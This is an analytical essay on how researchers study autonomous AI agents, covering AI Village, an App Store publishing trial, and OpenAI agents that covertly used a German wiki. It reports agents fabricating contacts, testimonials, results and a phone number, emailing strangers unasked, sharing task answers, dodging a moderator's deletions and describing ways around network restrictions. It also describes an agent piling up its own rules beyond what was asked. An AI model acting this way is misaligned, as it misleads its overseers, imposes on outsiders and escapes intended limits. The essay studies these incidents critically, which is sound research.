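Each agent in the Village has a Linux computer, internet access, a Google account with email, and access to a shared group chat. The organisers post a goal in the chat, repeat it in the agents' standing instructions and leave the agents to work out how to pursue it. From April to December 2025, they set 16 goals for 19 models from five companies (Tekofsky, 2026). Tekofsky, one of the organisers, reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents raised $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to a park for a performance of a story they had written, and recruited 39 people for an experiment that had no control condition.

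In *How the AI Village works*, the project's co-creator, Binksmith (2026), explains that on each turn the model receives a description of its situation, its memory file and a record of recent events, then picks one action, such as a click or a chat message. The server carries out the action and sends back a screenshot. After 40 actions, a prompt encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember, and the agent then starts a new session with those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so an agent may still be acting on something it wrote months earlier.

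In March 2026, the Village's agents sought out other people's agents, and that spring they repeated the charity fundraiser. They also built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into its code. By August the Village had grown to 27 agents, with 11 more in a side Village open to humans (*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, 2026). *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by an outside observer (Kozobarich, 2026), reports that the Village runs eight hours a day, twice as long as in June. The organisers have opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers.

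The organisers try not to interfere. Binksmith writes that they send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more during a 20-hour week. They send these extra messages to deal with technical faults, clear up confusion about the software or, sometimes, bring agents back to a goal they have abandoned. All of these messages appear in the group chat, so anyone reading the transcripts can see when the organisers stepped in. Other influences are easier to miss. Gemini agents get extra instructions about clicking because they kept making the same mistakes, and Kozobarich mentions an automatic nudge for agents that sit idle.

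### Closing the chat to viewers

For the first few months, anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. Viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. The organisers then closed the chat to viewers to see what the agents would do by themselves. Binksmith writes that the organisers could now be confident the agents' strategies were their own, but adds "probably", because the agents still read the web and receive email from strangers.

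By the end of 2025, the agents stayed on task longer and made fewer things up. People were no longer distracting them, but AI Digest's timeline lists several other changes in the same months, so the improvement may have had other causes.

| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| Early July or August | Chat closed to viewers |
| July 18 | Running time raised from two to three hours a day |
| August 18 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 join |
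| September 30 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 joins |
| October 22 | Running time raised to four hours a day, Claude Haiku 4.5 joins |

The date the chat closed is uncertain. Tekofsky places it midway through a merchandise-selling competition that ran from June 26 to mid-July, whereas Binksmith says the chat stayed open until August. The earlier date is within about three weeks of the change to a longer working day, and the later one is close to the arrival of three new models. With either date, a comparison of the weeks before and after would mix the effects of the closure with those of another change.

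The running time alone could account for a lot, since an agent that works at a constant pace gets twice as much done in four hours as in two. The goals changed too, and dollars raised can't be compared with newsletter subscribers. Tekofsky counts $200 in merchandise sales among the achievements with the chat closed, but the chat was still open to viewers during the first part of that competition. Even after it closed, viewers were often the agents' customers and readers.

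When the organisers repeated the fundraiser, they aimed for a similar number of hours, but other conditions had changed. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total, mainly because fewer people were following them. The closed chat probably contributed to the smaller following. AI fundraisers were also no longer a novelty, the agents promoted the appeal mostly to other AIs, and by then they had rules against contacting strangers. Given these differences, Tekofsky is right to reject the conclusion that the newer models were worse at raising money.

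The organisers could isolate the effect of the chat by copying the agents and their memories into two Villages with the same goal and hours, then letting viewers write in only one. The side Village is a step towards this, but it has fewer than half as many agents as the main one.

The organisers have already tested one explanation by rerunning a goal. In a competition to complete as many games as possible, agents announced in a shared chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. When the organisers reran the competition without the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it chose. This rerun is much better evidence about how agents influence one another than a comparison of two different months.

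### One copy of each model

Each model normally has only one agent in the Village, so, as in Wilson and colleagues' study, one agent's bad luck can look like a trait of its model. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these failures in its memory as software faults, which led it to treat later misclicks as faults too. It eventually published a plea for help from a "Trapped AI".

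Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern, which can't be answered from a single copy. If every model had the same 5 percent chance of falling into such a spiral, there would be a 62 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one of 19 models did, and that model would appear to have a distinctive temperament. Running ten fresh copies of Gemini on the same goal would show whether the spiral was common for that model.

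An agent's memory can preserve a mistake even after someone corrects it. In the sabotage game, the other agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an organiser confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand. Kozobarich found that one of them later recorded the episode as Claude Code "falsely claiming platform issues". That agent would then start each session with a false reason to distrust Claude Code.

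Shortening the notes can also change their meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded that the Village's agents were having repetitive conversations on social media sites for AIs, and it listed the threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it turned this practical note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". A researcher who saw only the later version might mistake it for a belief the model had from the start. Tekofsky could trace the warning to the repetitive threads because the earlier version survived.

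Binksmith describes one exception to the rule of one agent per model. The organisers ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent with different software, and in four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two. That suggests the Village's software wasn't limiting the model much. The comparison is weaker evidence about temperament, because it was a general impression of how well the agents worked.

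The organisers also remove agents, though rarely. They removed Grok 4 because it couldn't operate the Village's tools, and o3 after it had spread false information for months. While the agents were planning the park event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents lost more than eight hours because they believed the list was real.

Removing such an agent makes the group look more reliable even if no other agent improves, just as Moltbook's promotional share could rise after the shutdown without any agent becoming more promotional. The remaining agents may also improve because they no longer repeat its fabrications. To measure progress between early and late 2025, an analyst would have to include the removed agents in the early average and track the remaining ones separately.

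Newer agents have also had less time to go wrong, which may explain part of their apparent improvement. Tekofsky contrasts o3, which joined the Village in April, with GPT-5.2, which had shown none of the same failures by the end of the year but had been there for at most about six weeks. The differences were large enough that the improvement is probably real.

### Searching the agents' reasoning

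Some agents were mistaken about their own situation. In early 2025, they occasionally thought they were human and planned to attend their own events. By late 2025, they more often assumed they were being trained or tested. On December 31, Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct date in its reasoning but added "in this simulation". As with models that recognise laboratory tests, a remark like this doesn't show that the agent acted on the belief. Researchers could check whether false claims were more common in sessions with such remarks, though some other source of confusion might lead an agent to make both the remarks and the false claims.

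The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for deception and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it intended to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a web address that didn't exist or an action it had never taken. A few months earlier, Tekofsky (2025) had written in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the team hadn't noticed any such cases. Some of the 64 may have happened after that, but the contrast suggests that people watching the agents had missed rare events that a systematic search could find.

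The 64 cases amount to about one in 1,700 summaries. This figure doesn't measure how often agents deceive when they have the chance, because many summaries probably concern routine clicking and typing. If only 2,000 summaries covered moments when an agent could have faked a result, the rate among them would be 3.2 percent. The search could also have missed cases, since a summary may leave out the sentence in which the agent stated its plan.

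A search for stated intentions will also miss false claims that an agent makes without stating an intention. When o3 couldn't find some data, it would often invent a plausible placeholder, which it might describe as synthetic in its notes. When it later condensed its memory, it could lose that label but keep the data, and it would then report the data as real. Its reasoning on the day of the report might not mention making anything up.

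False claims can also grow as agents pass them on. In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. The only one that answered, Heifer International, declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had turned the tool down but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, this became a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Opus 4.1 repeated it even though its memory contained the rejection alongside Sonnet's version of events.

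Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in these exchanges and suggests that the models held contradictory beliefs without noticing. They may also have used whichever note best suited a persuasive email. The full transcripts show how the claim passed from agent to agent, which would be very difficult to trace from the emails alone.

Summaries of those transcripts also need checking. For example, the Claude model that wrote the entry on this goal in AI Digest's timeline reported that the charities sent no replies.

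### Emails to strangers

For the poverty campaign and a later one for a puzzle game, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or inventions, including testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The number delivered is a better measure of the harm than the number attempted, but it understates what the agents were inclined to do.

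Differences between models are hard to judge from these emails because some agents sent far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky tentatively calls it the Village's most honest agent. But in the puzzle campaign, the Claude agents' emails typically started to become inaccurate only after the first five to ten, so Gemini may have stopped too early to show the same pattern.

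In December, the organisers gave the agents a new goal of performing as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if someone confirmed that they appreciated it. The kickoff message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), doesn't mention email, but the agents chose to email thank-you notes to well-known programmers and educators. These emails fall in the middle of the scale of how unscripted an act is, because people had told the agents to do kind acts, and to do many of them, but the agents picked the method and the recipients.

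One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the Village's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made to Go's code. It needed several short sessions to fill in the recipient, subject and text. After sending the email, it checked that its Sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages and declared the act complete.

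The email to Pike didn't count as a completed act under the organisers' rule, because he hadn't confirmed that he appreciated it. He responded publicly with fury. AI Digest's account, which a model also wrote, lists 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed positive reply. Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, wrote back to complain. The agents had been counting sent emails, which they could easily verify.

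Researchers who only read Moltbook impose nothing on people outside the study. The Village's organisers also left their agents alone, but this allowed the agents to interfere with strangers who had never agreed to take part. Willison objects to letting software send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He thinks a human should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He argues that the mistakes in the emails are irrelevant to this objection, because agents will obviously make mistakes.

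Binksmith replied that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, and that they needed email accounts because the project studies real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but accepted that people had reacted worse than the team expected and that the team should probably have acted during the poverty goal. On December 26, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and then also to stop commenting on or submitting changes to other people's code on GitHub.

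Willison first wondered why they hadn't disabled the accounts. He then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free email account elsewhere, so an instruction was needed anyway.

The organisers have since gone further and adopted a rule close to what he wanted. An agent that wants to contact a person or post on a site meant for people must first submit the recipient and the text through a special tool. The organisers approve it only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still answer people who write to them first.

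The autumn campaigns averaged about 30 attempted emails per working day, so one person could review them in half an hour, at a minute each. If the reviewer refuses a request, researchers can still study whom the agent tried to contact and what it would have written, without anyone receiving the message. However, they lose any reply, and the agent may learn from the refusal and stop making requests.

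The new rules also make later behaviour harder to interpret. If the agents email few strangers in 2026, it may be because newer models have better judgement, or because they are following an instruction that the agents of 2025 didn't have. Some agents also restrict themselves more than the instruction requires. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* describes an agent called Luna whose memory had filled up with its own rules against bothering anyone, even though its goal at the time was to contact other AIs. An agent's notes can therefore extend a restriction well beyond what the organisers intended.

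Village agents don't need approval to contact other AIs, though people own those AIs and the sites they use. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, the Village's Claude Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. If someone collected those comments to study how agents converse, 99.9 percent of their data would come from a single agent in a research project.

Outsiders can influence the Village's agents in return. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent from a network called Mycelnet sent them a paper showing that they posted about twice as often in the first half hour of a session. The Village's agents checked this against their chat logs and spent much of the week researching the pattern. Because they then knew about the finding, later data are a poor test of whether it holds in general.

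### An agent publishes an app

AI Village is an open-world evaluation, in which researchers give agents a small number of long, real tasks and judge the results mainly by reading the logs. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, including Tekofsky, propose the term in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). These evaluations usually take place on live services and allow people to help when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The category is loose enough to include a project in which Claude agents built a compiler inside a sealed environment.

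Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Developers can train on any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, which can inflate scores. But an agent may also fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, even if it could have done the rest of the task.

For their own trial, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and waiting for a reviewer. The agent ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and had a virtual Mac and email, GitHub and Apple accounts. The researchers first did two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue.

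In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved it ten days later. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page shows a badly formatted screenshot. The reviewers raised no substantial objections, so the trial couldn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

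People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues consider four of these interventions unavoidable, because Apple's rules required a person, the researchers had reserved the final release for themselves, or OpenClaw had crashed. The fifth, which was avoidable, came when the agent lost track of login details it had already received and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored key that let it continue without logging in.

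The headline count of one avoidable intervention depends on blaming the crash on infrastructure, which the researchers acknowledge was a judgement call. Someone deciding whether to use such an agent might count the crash against it, since a user would also have to restart it. The researchers describe each intervention, so readers can decide for themselves how to classify it.

The logs also contained a failure that nobody noticed at the time, so nobody intervened. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent made one up. It had asked for help with the login details but didn't ask for help with the phone number. In an essay about the trial published in April, Kapoor and colleagues counted this as the second of two errors. Anyone who checked only whether Apple had approved the app would have missed it.

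The run cost about $1,000 in model use. Building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had the agent wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. During the wait, the agent started handing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. If it was checking continuously for ten days at those two rates, it must have made the change after about eight hours, and the wait would otherwise have cost around $8,400.

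Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before publishing it. They were concerned that someone could set up such an agent once and then use it to submit many spam apps. The trial took some of an Apple reviewer's time, but one working app is a much smaller imposition than hundreds of emails, and a person had to approve its release.

They make six recommendations for studies of this kind, and AI Village already meets some of them.

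| Recommendation | App Store trial | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| State what ability the study measures | Getting a simple app published | Broad interest in abilities, habits and group behaviour |
| Record each intervention and the reason for it | Five, with reasons | Organisers' messages visible in the chat |
| Analyse the logs and release them | Full logs released | Replays public, full data open to researchers |
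| Monitor the agent as it runs | Daily checks by people | Live viewing, and approval of outreach since the email complaints |
| Hold dry runs | Two | Goals usually run once, live |
| Report the cost | About $1,000 | About $10,000 a month in mid-2026 |

The researchers missed the invented phone number in their daily checks. They suggest adding a second agent that reads the first one's actions as they happen and flags anything unusual. This might have caught the number before the form went to Apple and stopped the Village's invented testimonials before they reached a journalist. The second agent would also make mistakes, so a study that used one would need to report its false alarms and misses.

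### When help spoils the result

Helping an agent past an obstacle makes sense if researchers want to know what it can do. Suppose an agent can do all five steps of a task, but each step has a 20 percent chance of being blocked by a fault unrelated to its ability. Without help, the agent will finish 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If a person clears the faults, it will finish every time, which better reflects its ability. One success then shows that the task is possible, but not how often the agent would finish without help.

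The same help undermines a study of what an agent tends to do, because the agent's response to the obstacle is part of what researchers are studying. An agent that can't proceed might ask someone, give up, look for a way around the restriction or make something up. If a researcher had typed a phone number into Apple's form, the app would still have been published, but the trial would have lost its only example of the agent inventing personal details.

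Suppose an agent would meet 20 forms asking for information it doesn't have, and would invent an answer on six of them. If researchers fill in 15 of the forms beforehand, chosen at random, there is a 13 percent chance that they see no invented answers. In practice, people step in where an agent is struggling rather than at random, and those may be the places where it is most likely to make something up.

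Instructions can have a similar effect. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it and would judge it on avoidable requests for help. They argue that this does little harm in a study of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. That is true of a success, but a failure would be harder to interpret. They also acknowledge that the instruction may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number instead of asking for it. The trial is therefore good evidence that an agent can get an app into the store, but it is a poor guide to how often agents invent details when they are not judged on their requests for help.

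When agents in AI Village wander far from a goal, the organisers sometimes steer them back to see how well they can do it, and sometimes leave them alone to see where they end up. Analysts can use the transcripts to study either question if they account for the steering messages.

Suppose ten agents start working on a goal on Monday, four of them drift into building spreadsheets, and the organisers redirect those four on Wednesday. By Friday all ten are working on the goal. An analyst studying ability can use Friday's work, but one studying whether agents keep to their goals would miss the drift by looking only at Friday's data or by excluding the four redirected agents. That analyst should count the four as having drifted by Wednesday and treat their later work as a response to the organisers.

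## Reconstructing agent activity on a German wiki from public traces

Researchers who come across somebody else's agents have only what the website saved, whereas AI Village's organisers could use complete transcripts to trace a false claim that spread among their agents. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public sites between May and July. About 17,000 were on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. They published the posts on collusion.wiki on September 4 with a report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

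The agents were doing a timed task that involved looking up facts online. Their developers meant them only to read the web, but the agents also posted on it, mostly to exchange answers and tips. The researchers concluded that the agents belonged to OpenAI, and the company confirmed this the next day.

### From a guess to a wiki

The search began after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, to list kinds of software that agents might be able to post on. Its answers included early wikis. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they asked Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. The researchers used several methods, so both accounts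 may be right. Asking a model is a sensible way to find some agents, but it leads only to places that a model would think of.

Agents were unusually easy to recognise on DSEWiki because hardly anyone else used it. The wiki had received 20 edits in ten years. At that rate, we would expect about 0.2 edits in the 40 days between the agents' first and last posts there, so its regular users can't account for the thousands made in that period.

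Spam programs also flood neglected wikis, but they would be unlikely to discuss how many cashiers hold master's degrees, which appears to be the subject of one page. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) reports that the researchers also relied on how fast the posts appeared and on the posters calling themselves and one another agents.

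The task's design explains why answers were worth posting. Agents usually faced five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 44 minutes, and then only 65 seconds to answer a follow-up question it hadn't seen before. An agent that learned the follow-up question from another agent's post could work out the answer during its break.

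Published counts of the posts differ because they cover different things. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki, while the researchers counted roughly 17,000 there and 18,000 across all the sites they examined. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, which is about 4.6 edits per name by the researchers' DSEWiki count. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* puts the number of agents in the thousands. That figure can't be derived from the number of names, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

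| Date in 2026 | Events on DSEWiki |
|---|---|
| May 24 | First successful post, followed by lists of useful links |
| June 2 | The moderator notices and cleans up |
| June 16 | Agents start messaging one another, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages alphabetically |
| June 21 | First visits from addresses linked to OpenAI |
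| June 22 | The agents stop |
| June 26 | Visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI |
| July 1 and 2 | A last burst of edits, on a different topic |

### Whose agents were they?

About half of the authors chose names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The names alone are weak evidence of a connection because anyone can type a name. Someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have picked names like these, and a model from another company might call itself an OpenAI model because its training data probably included many conversations with ChatGPT.

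An agent that reads a page full of OpenAI names may choose a similar one, so the 1,800 names are not independent pieces of evidence. Some names on the wiki were certainly false, since the researchers found agents posing as the site's moderators.

The wiki's logs record the internet address behind each edit. Addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out servers, account for 98.5 percent of the suspected agent edits. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other businesses, and an impostor could rent a server there cheaply. The figure is therefore better evidence that most of the edits had a common source than that the source was OpenAI. Thousands of unrelated people sending their agents to the wiki would probably have used a wider mix of hosting companies.

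A percentage like this can be circular if investigators use the addresses to decide which edits came from agents. This hardly matters on DSEWiki, because there was almost no other traffic to confuse with the agents'. On a busy site, the circularity could produce a high percentage with no evidence behind it.

An address also identifies only the last computer a message passed through. The researchers found agents using Tor, which conceals a visitor's address, as well as servers at Amazon and DigitalOcean. The roughly 250 edits from outside Azure may therefore have come from the same agents. Someone else's agents could also have posted through a rented Azure machine.

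Visits from OpenAI's own IP addresses are harder to fake. DSEWiki publishes the IP addresses of people who only read it, so the researchers could see that visitors linked to OpenAI first arrived on June 21, a day before the agents stopped. If that first visit had come on a random day of the agents' 30-day run, the chance of it falling in the last two days would have been only 7 percent. The researchers think OpenAI discovered the posts and intervened.

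That is probably right, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. The agents were also busiest that week, so staff were more likely to notice them then. The task might have been due to finish on June 22 anyway. If OpenAI did step in, it didn't keep all its agents off the wiki, because some returned on July 1.

The 33 addresses that visited on June 26 accounted for 30 percent of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. One person can use several addresses and an office can share one, so the visitors weren't necessarily 33 employees. But nobody had written publicly about the wiki yet, and that many visits from one company to a nearly abandoned German site can hardly be a coincidence.

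Some related traffic is easier to misread. eSecurity Planet mentions visits from ChatGPT-User, an OpenAI service that fetches web pages. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, OpenAI describes these fetches as responses to users' requests. Someone who asked ChatGPT to summarise a wiki page could therefore have caused such a visit. Any other program could also copy the service's name, which is just a line of text in the request.

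A cryptographic signature would be better evidence. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, a page about a different OpenAI product, explains that websites can check the agent's requests against a key that OpenAI publishes. Cloudflare also classes this agent as one that end users can control, so a valid signature would show whose software made the request but not who instructed it.

OpenAI's statements settle most of the remaining doubt about which company ran the agents. Before publication, a spokesperson said the company couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen, but added that the activity in Germany had nothing to do with Hugging Face. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and classed it as misalignment, meaning that a model had not behaved as its developers intended. Until then, the attribution had been partly an educated guess, as Ars Technica's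 *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes.

A company has little to gain from falsely admitting to such an incident, and OpenAI could check its own logs. But the admission is easy to read too broadly. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the incident without confirming each of the 18,000 posts, and Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company did not say what it had known or when it found out.

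The evidence on that last point is mixed. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", but the first visits from OpenAI addresses came almost eleven weeks before publication. Employees may have opened the wiki in June without telling senior managers. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI knew about the agents' activity before the Hugging Face attack in July. The visits are evidence that some people at the company knew, but not that senior managers did.

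In a footnote to its reply to Congress, OpenAI had also referred to "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. That wording is too vague to identify the wiki or to show whether the lookup task was part of training or testing, which the researchers couldn't determine either.

### The moderator's deletions

Only the wiki's moderator was both watching the agents on the site and trying to stop them. The moderator began deleting their pages in June, but the agents kept posting. On June 19, an agent warned the others that the "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and gave the address of a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

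The clean-up was a platform intervention, though not one designed as a study, and it changed what researchers can measure. Backup pages raise the page count without adding new material. If a quarter of the agents' pages were backups, for example, the page count would overstate the amount of new material by a third. Some of the agents' apparent persistence was also a response to the moderator. On a wiki that nobody was cleaning, they would have had no reason to make copies or name them ZZZ.

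The alphabetical order could serve as a rough natural experiment. Until the agents noticed it, whether the moderator had reached a page depended mostly on the page's name. Researchers could compare pages just before the point the moderator had reached in the alphabet with pages just after it, and see whether agents whose pages were deleted reposted them, moved elsewhere or gave up. The comparison would be limited because many pages took their names from a data source, so neighbouring pages may belong to the same task, and because agents whose pages survived could still read complaints from those whose pages hadn't. After the warning, agents could choose names to avoid deletion, so the comparison would no longer work.

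Deletion also damaged the record. The researchers rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, but a few pages are permanently lost. Fractal, another site the agents used, keeps every edit longer than 100 characters.

The losses are unlikely to be random. An agent can share the answer to a numerical question in 20 characters, but needs much more space to explain a way of avoiding deletion. If short edits were lost with their pages, the surviving text would make the agents look more focused on strategy than they were. The researchers describe only a few pages as unrecoverable, so the distortion is probably small.

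The researchers removed personal information from their published copy, along with everything they judged to be ordinary human traffic except the moderators' deletions. This protects people who used the wiki, but nobody can check from the copy alone whether the researchers mistook an agent for a human. Their judgement mattered most where agents posed as moderators, because a deletion notice could then have come from an agent or a human moderator.

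In a second Reuters article, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said the clean-up took hours of his time. He put the responsibility on "the people and organizations behind" the agents.

### Posts without the private reasoning

The researchers could read what the agents posted, but not the reasoning the models wrote before posting, which OpenAI keeps. They acknowledge that this reasoning would probably contain much better evidence about the agents' motives.

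Agents could leave exactly the same post for different reasons. Suppose an agent posts the answer to its second question. It may have known that its developers didn't want it to post and decided that finishing the task mattered more. It may have assumed that it was allowed to do anything it technically could. Or it may have found a page where other agents were sharing answers and followed their example.

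The third possibility affects how unscripted the posts were. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment, so it is unlikely that anyone at the company told the agents to use the wiki. But an agent that arrived on June 20 could read thousands of messages from earlier agents, including requests for answers. Its post would be a response to those messages, much as an agent on Moltbook may follow a suggestion in the site's instruction file. The first few posts in May are therefore better evidence of what agents do unprompted than the thousands that followed.

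It is also unclear how later agents found such an obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents that used it, so that new copies of the model could go to it without searching. Or an agent searching for the same statistic might have come across another agent's page. The first explanation would mean that the model had learned the habit in training, while the second would require only a search engine. The agents' reasoning might show whether they went straight to the wiki or found it through a search.

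Even a clear statement on the wiki may be false. On June 20, an agent described a way around one of OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it worked. Without the second agent's log, readers can't tell whether the agent succeeded, misread an error message or invented the result, as AI Village's agents sometimes did. Agents that read the messages but wrote nothing don't appear in the posts.

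In the separate Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let staff from the evaluator METR (2026) and Redwood Research work at its offices for six days, and those staff could quote the agents' reasoning from transcripts.

An agent's private reasoning would at least show what it had read and tried before it posted, although a model's stated reasons can be rationalisations. Without that record, outsiders have tended to describe the agents' character. One academic who read some of the messages told Reuters that they resembled an underground network "hell-bent" on a mission. That may be a fair description of how the messages read, but 65-second deadlines and a page of other agents' answers could produce similar prose.

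### Searching for more sites

Within hours of publication, volunteers were using the posts to look for similar ones. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios reported that Swarmchasers, a Discord group he belongs to, had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

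Reuters compared the findings of six individuals or teams. Their counts differed, but everyone the reporters spoke to had found more than ten sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group had credible finds on 23. Investigators matched usernames or strings of data, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

These methods can only find agents that resemble the ones on DSEWiki. They would probably miss an agent that used ordinary names, worked on a different task or wrote in Japanese. The searches can also make a group look more uniform than it is. About half the authors on DSEWiki had names that suggested OpenAI, but a search for "OpenAI" in usernames would return only authors with such names. Citing those names as evidence that OpenAI ran all the agents it found would then be circular.

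Von Arx was right to tell Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." Even close agreement between two teams wouldn't show that they had found most of the sites. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two catches and counting the animals that appear in both. If two teams each found 20 sites and 16 were on both lists, this method would estimate a total of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, of which the teams had found 24. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams searched for the names from DSEWiki, and another 100 sites contained none of those names, both would miss all 100 and the estimate would still be 25.

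*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) examined scans on a web security service and found agent activity from at least March 6, more than two months before the first agent post on DSEWiki on May 24. It linked some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. In total, it identified about 30,000 scans that might have come from agents, some as early as November 2025, and graded the evidence by confidence. The date of the first DSEWiki post is therefore a poor guide to when agents began behaving this way.

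Many of the volunteers' finds remain unconfirmed. Most consist of a handful of posts, with few details to match. If a short username had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on a given wiki for unrelated reasons, a program that checked 5,000 wikis would produce about five false matches. A long string of data is much less likely to match by accident. But the volunteers usually can't see who was running the agents. The owners of several small sites didn't answer Reuters, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki when Axios published its article.

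*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (Nolan, 2026) reports close to 30 edits between May and July on the chemistry wiki, one of the better-documented finds. The edits included links to help other agents with their tasks. Their dates and purpose fit the activity on DSEWiki, so a coincidence is unlikely.

A site's owner can investigate much more thoroughly than a volunteer because the owner has the server's private logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own investigation on October 5. It found unapproved edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool. Some agents had left notes about their tasks, but Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes a statement that these "did not appear to turn into coordination". This finding helps balance the evidence from DSEWiki, since people who search for messages between agents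 will mostly find agents that talk to each other.

The foundation's search was also biased because it focused on agents operated by OpenAI, so its results can't show whether other companies' agents did the same. The text of Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) makes clear that the foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents, but some headlines omit that qualification.

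### Imitators and errors after publication

The researchers released their data so that others could check it, and Willison turned it into a public, searchable database. This made it easy to find more sites, but also to forge evidence. After September 4, anyone could copy a name like "OAIResearchMar26" and a few typical phrases about Iowa onto an old wiki. Agents that browse the web can also read about DSEWiki, and some may start using it as a result.

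Moltchat Agent Commons' *The 2026 wiki swarm*, an anonymous page on a site that offers agents their own wiki, claims that agents from other cloud providers began using the same boards after the disclosure. This claim is unverified. The page does show that the publicity inspired at least one imitation, because it presents the new site as a better place for such messages, where nobody will delete them.

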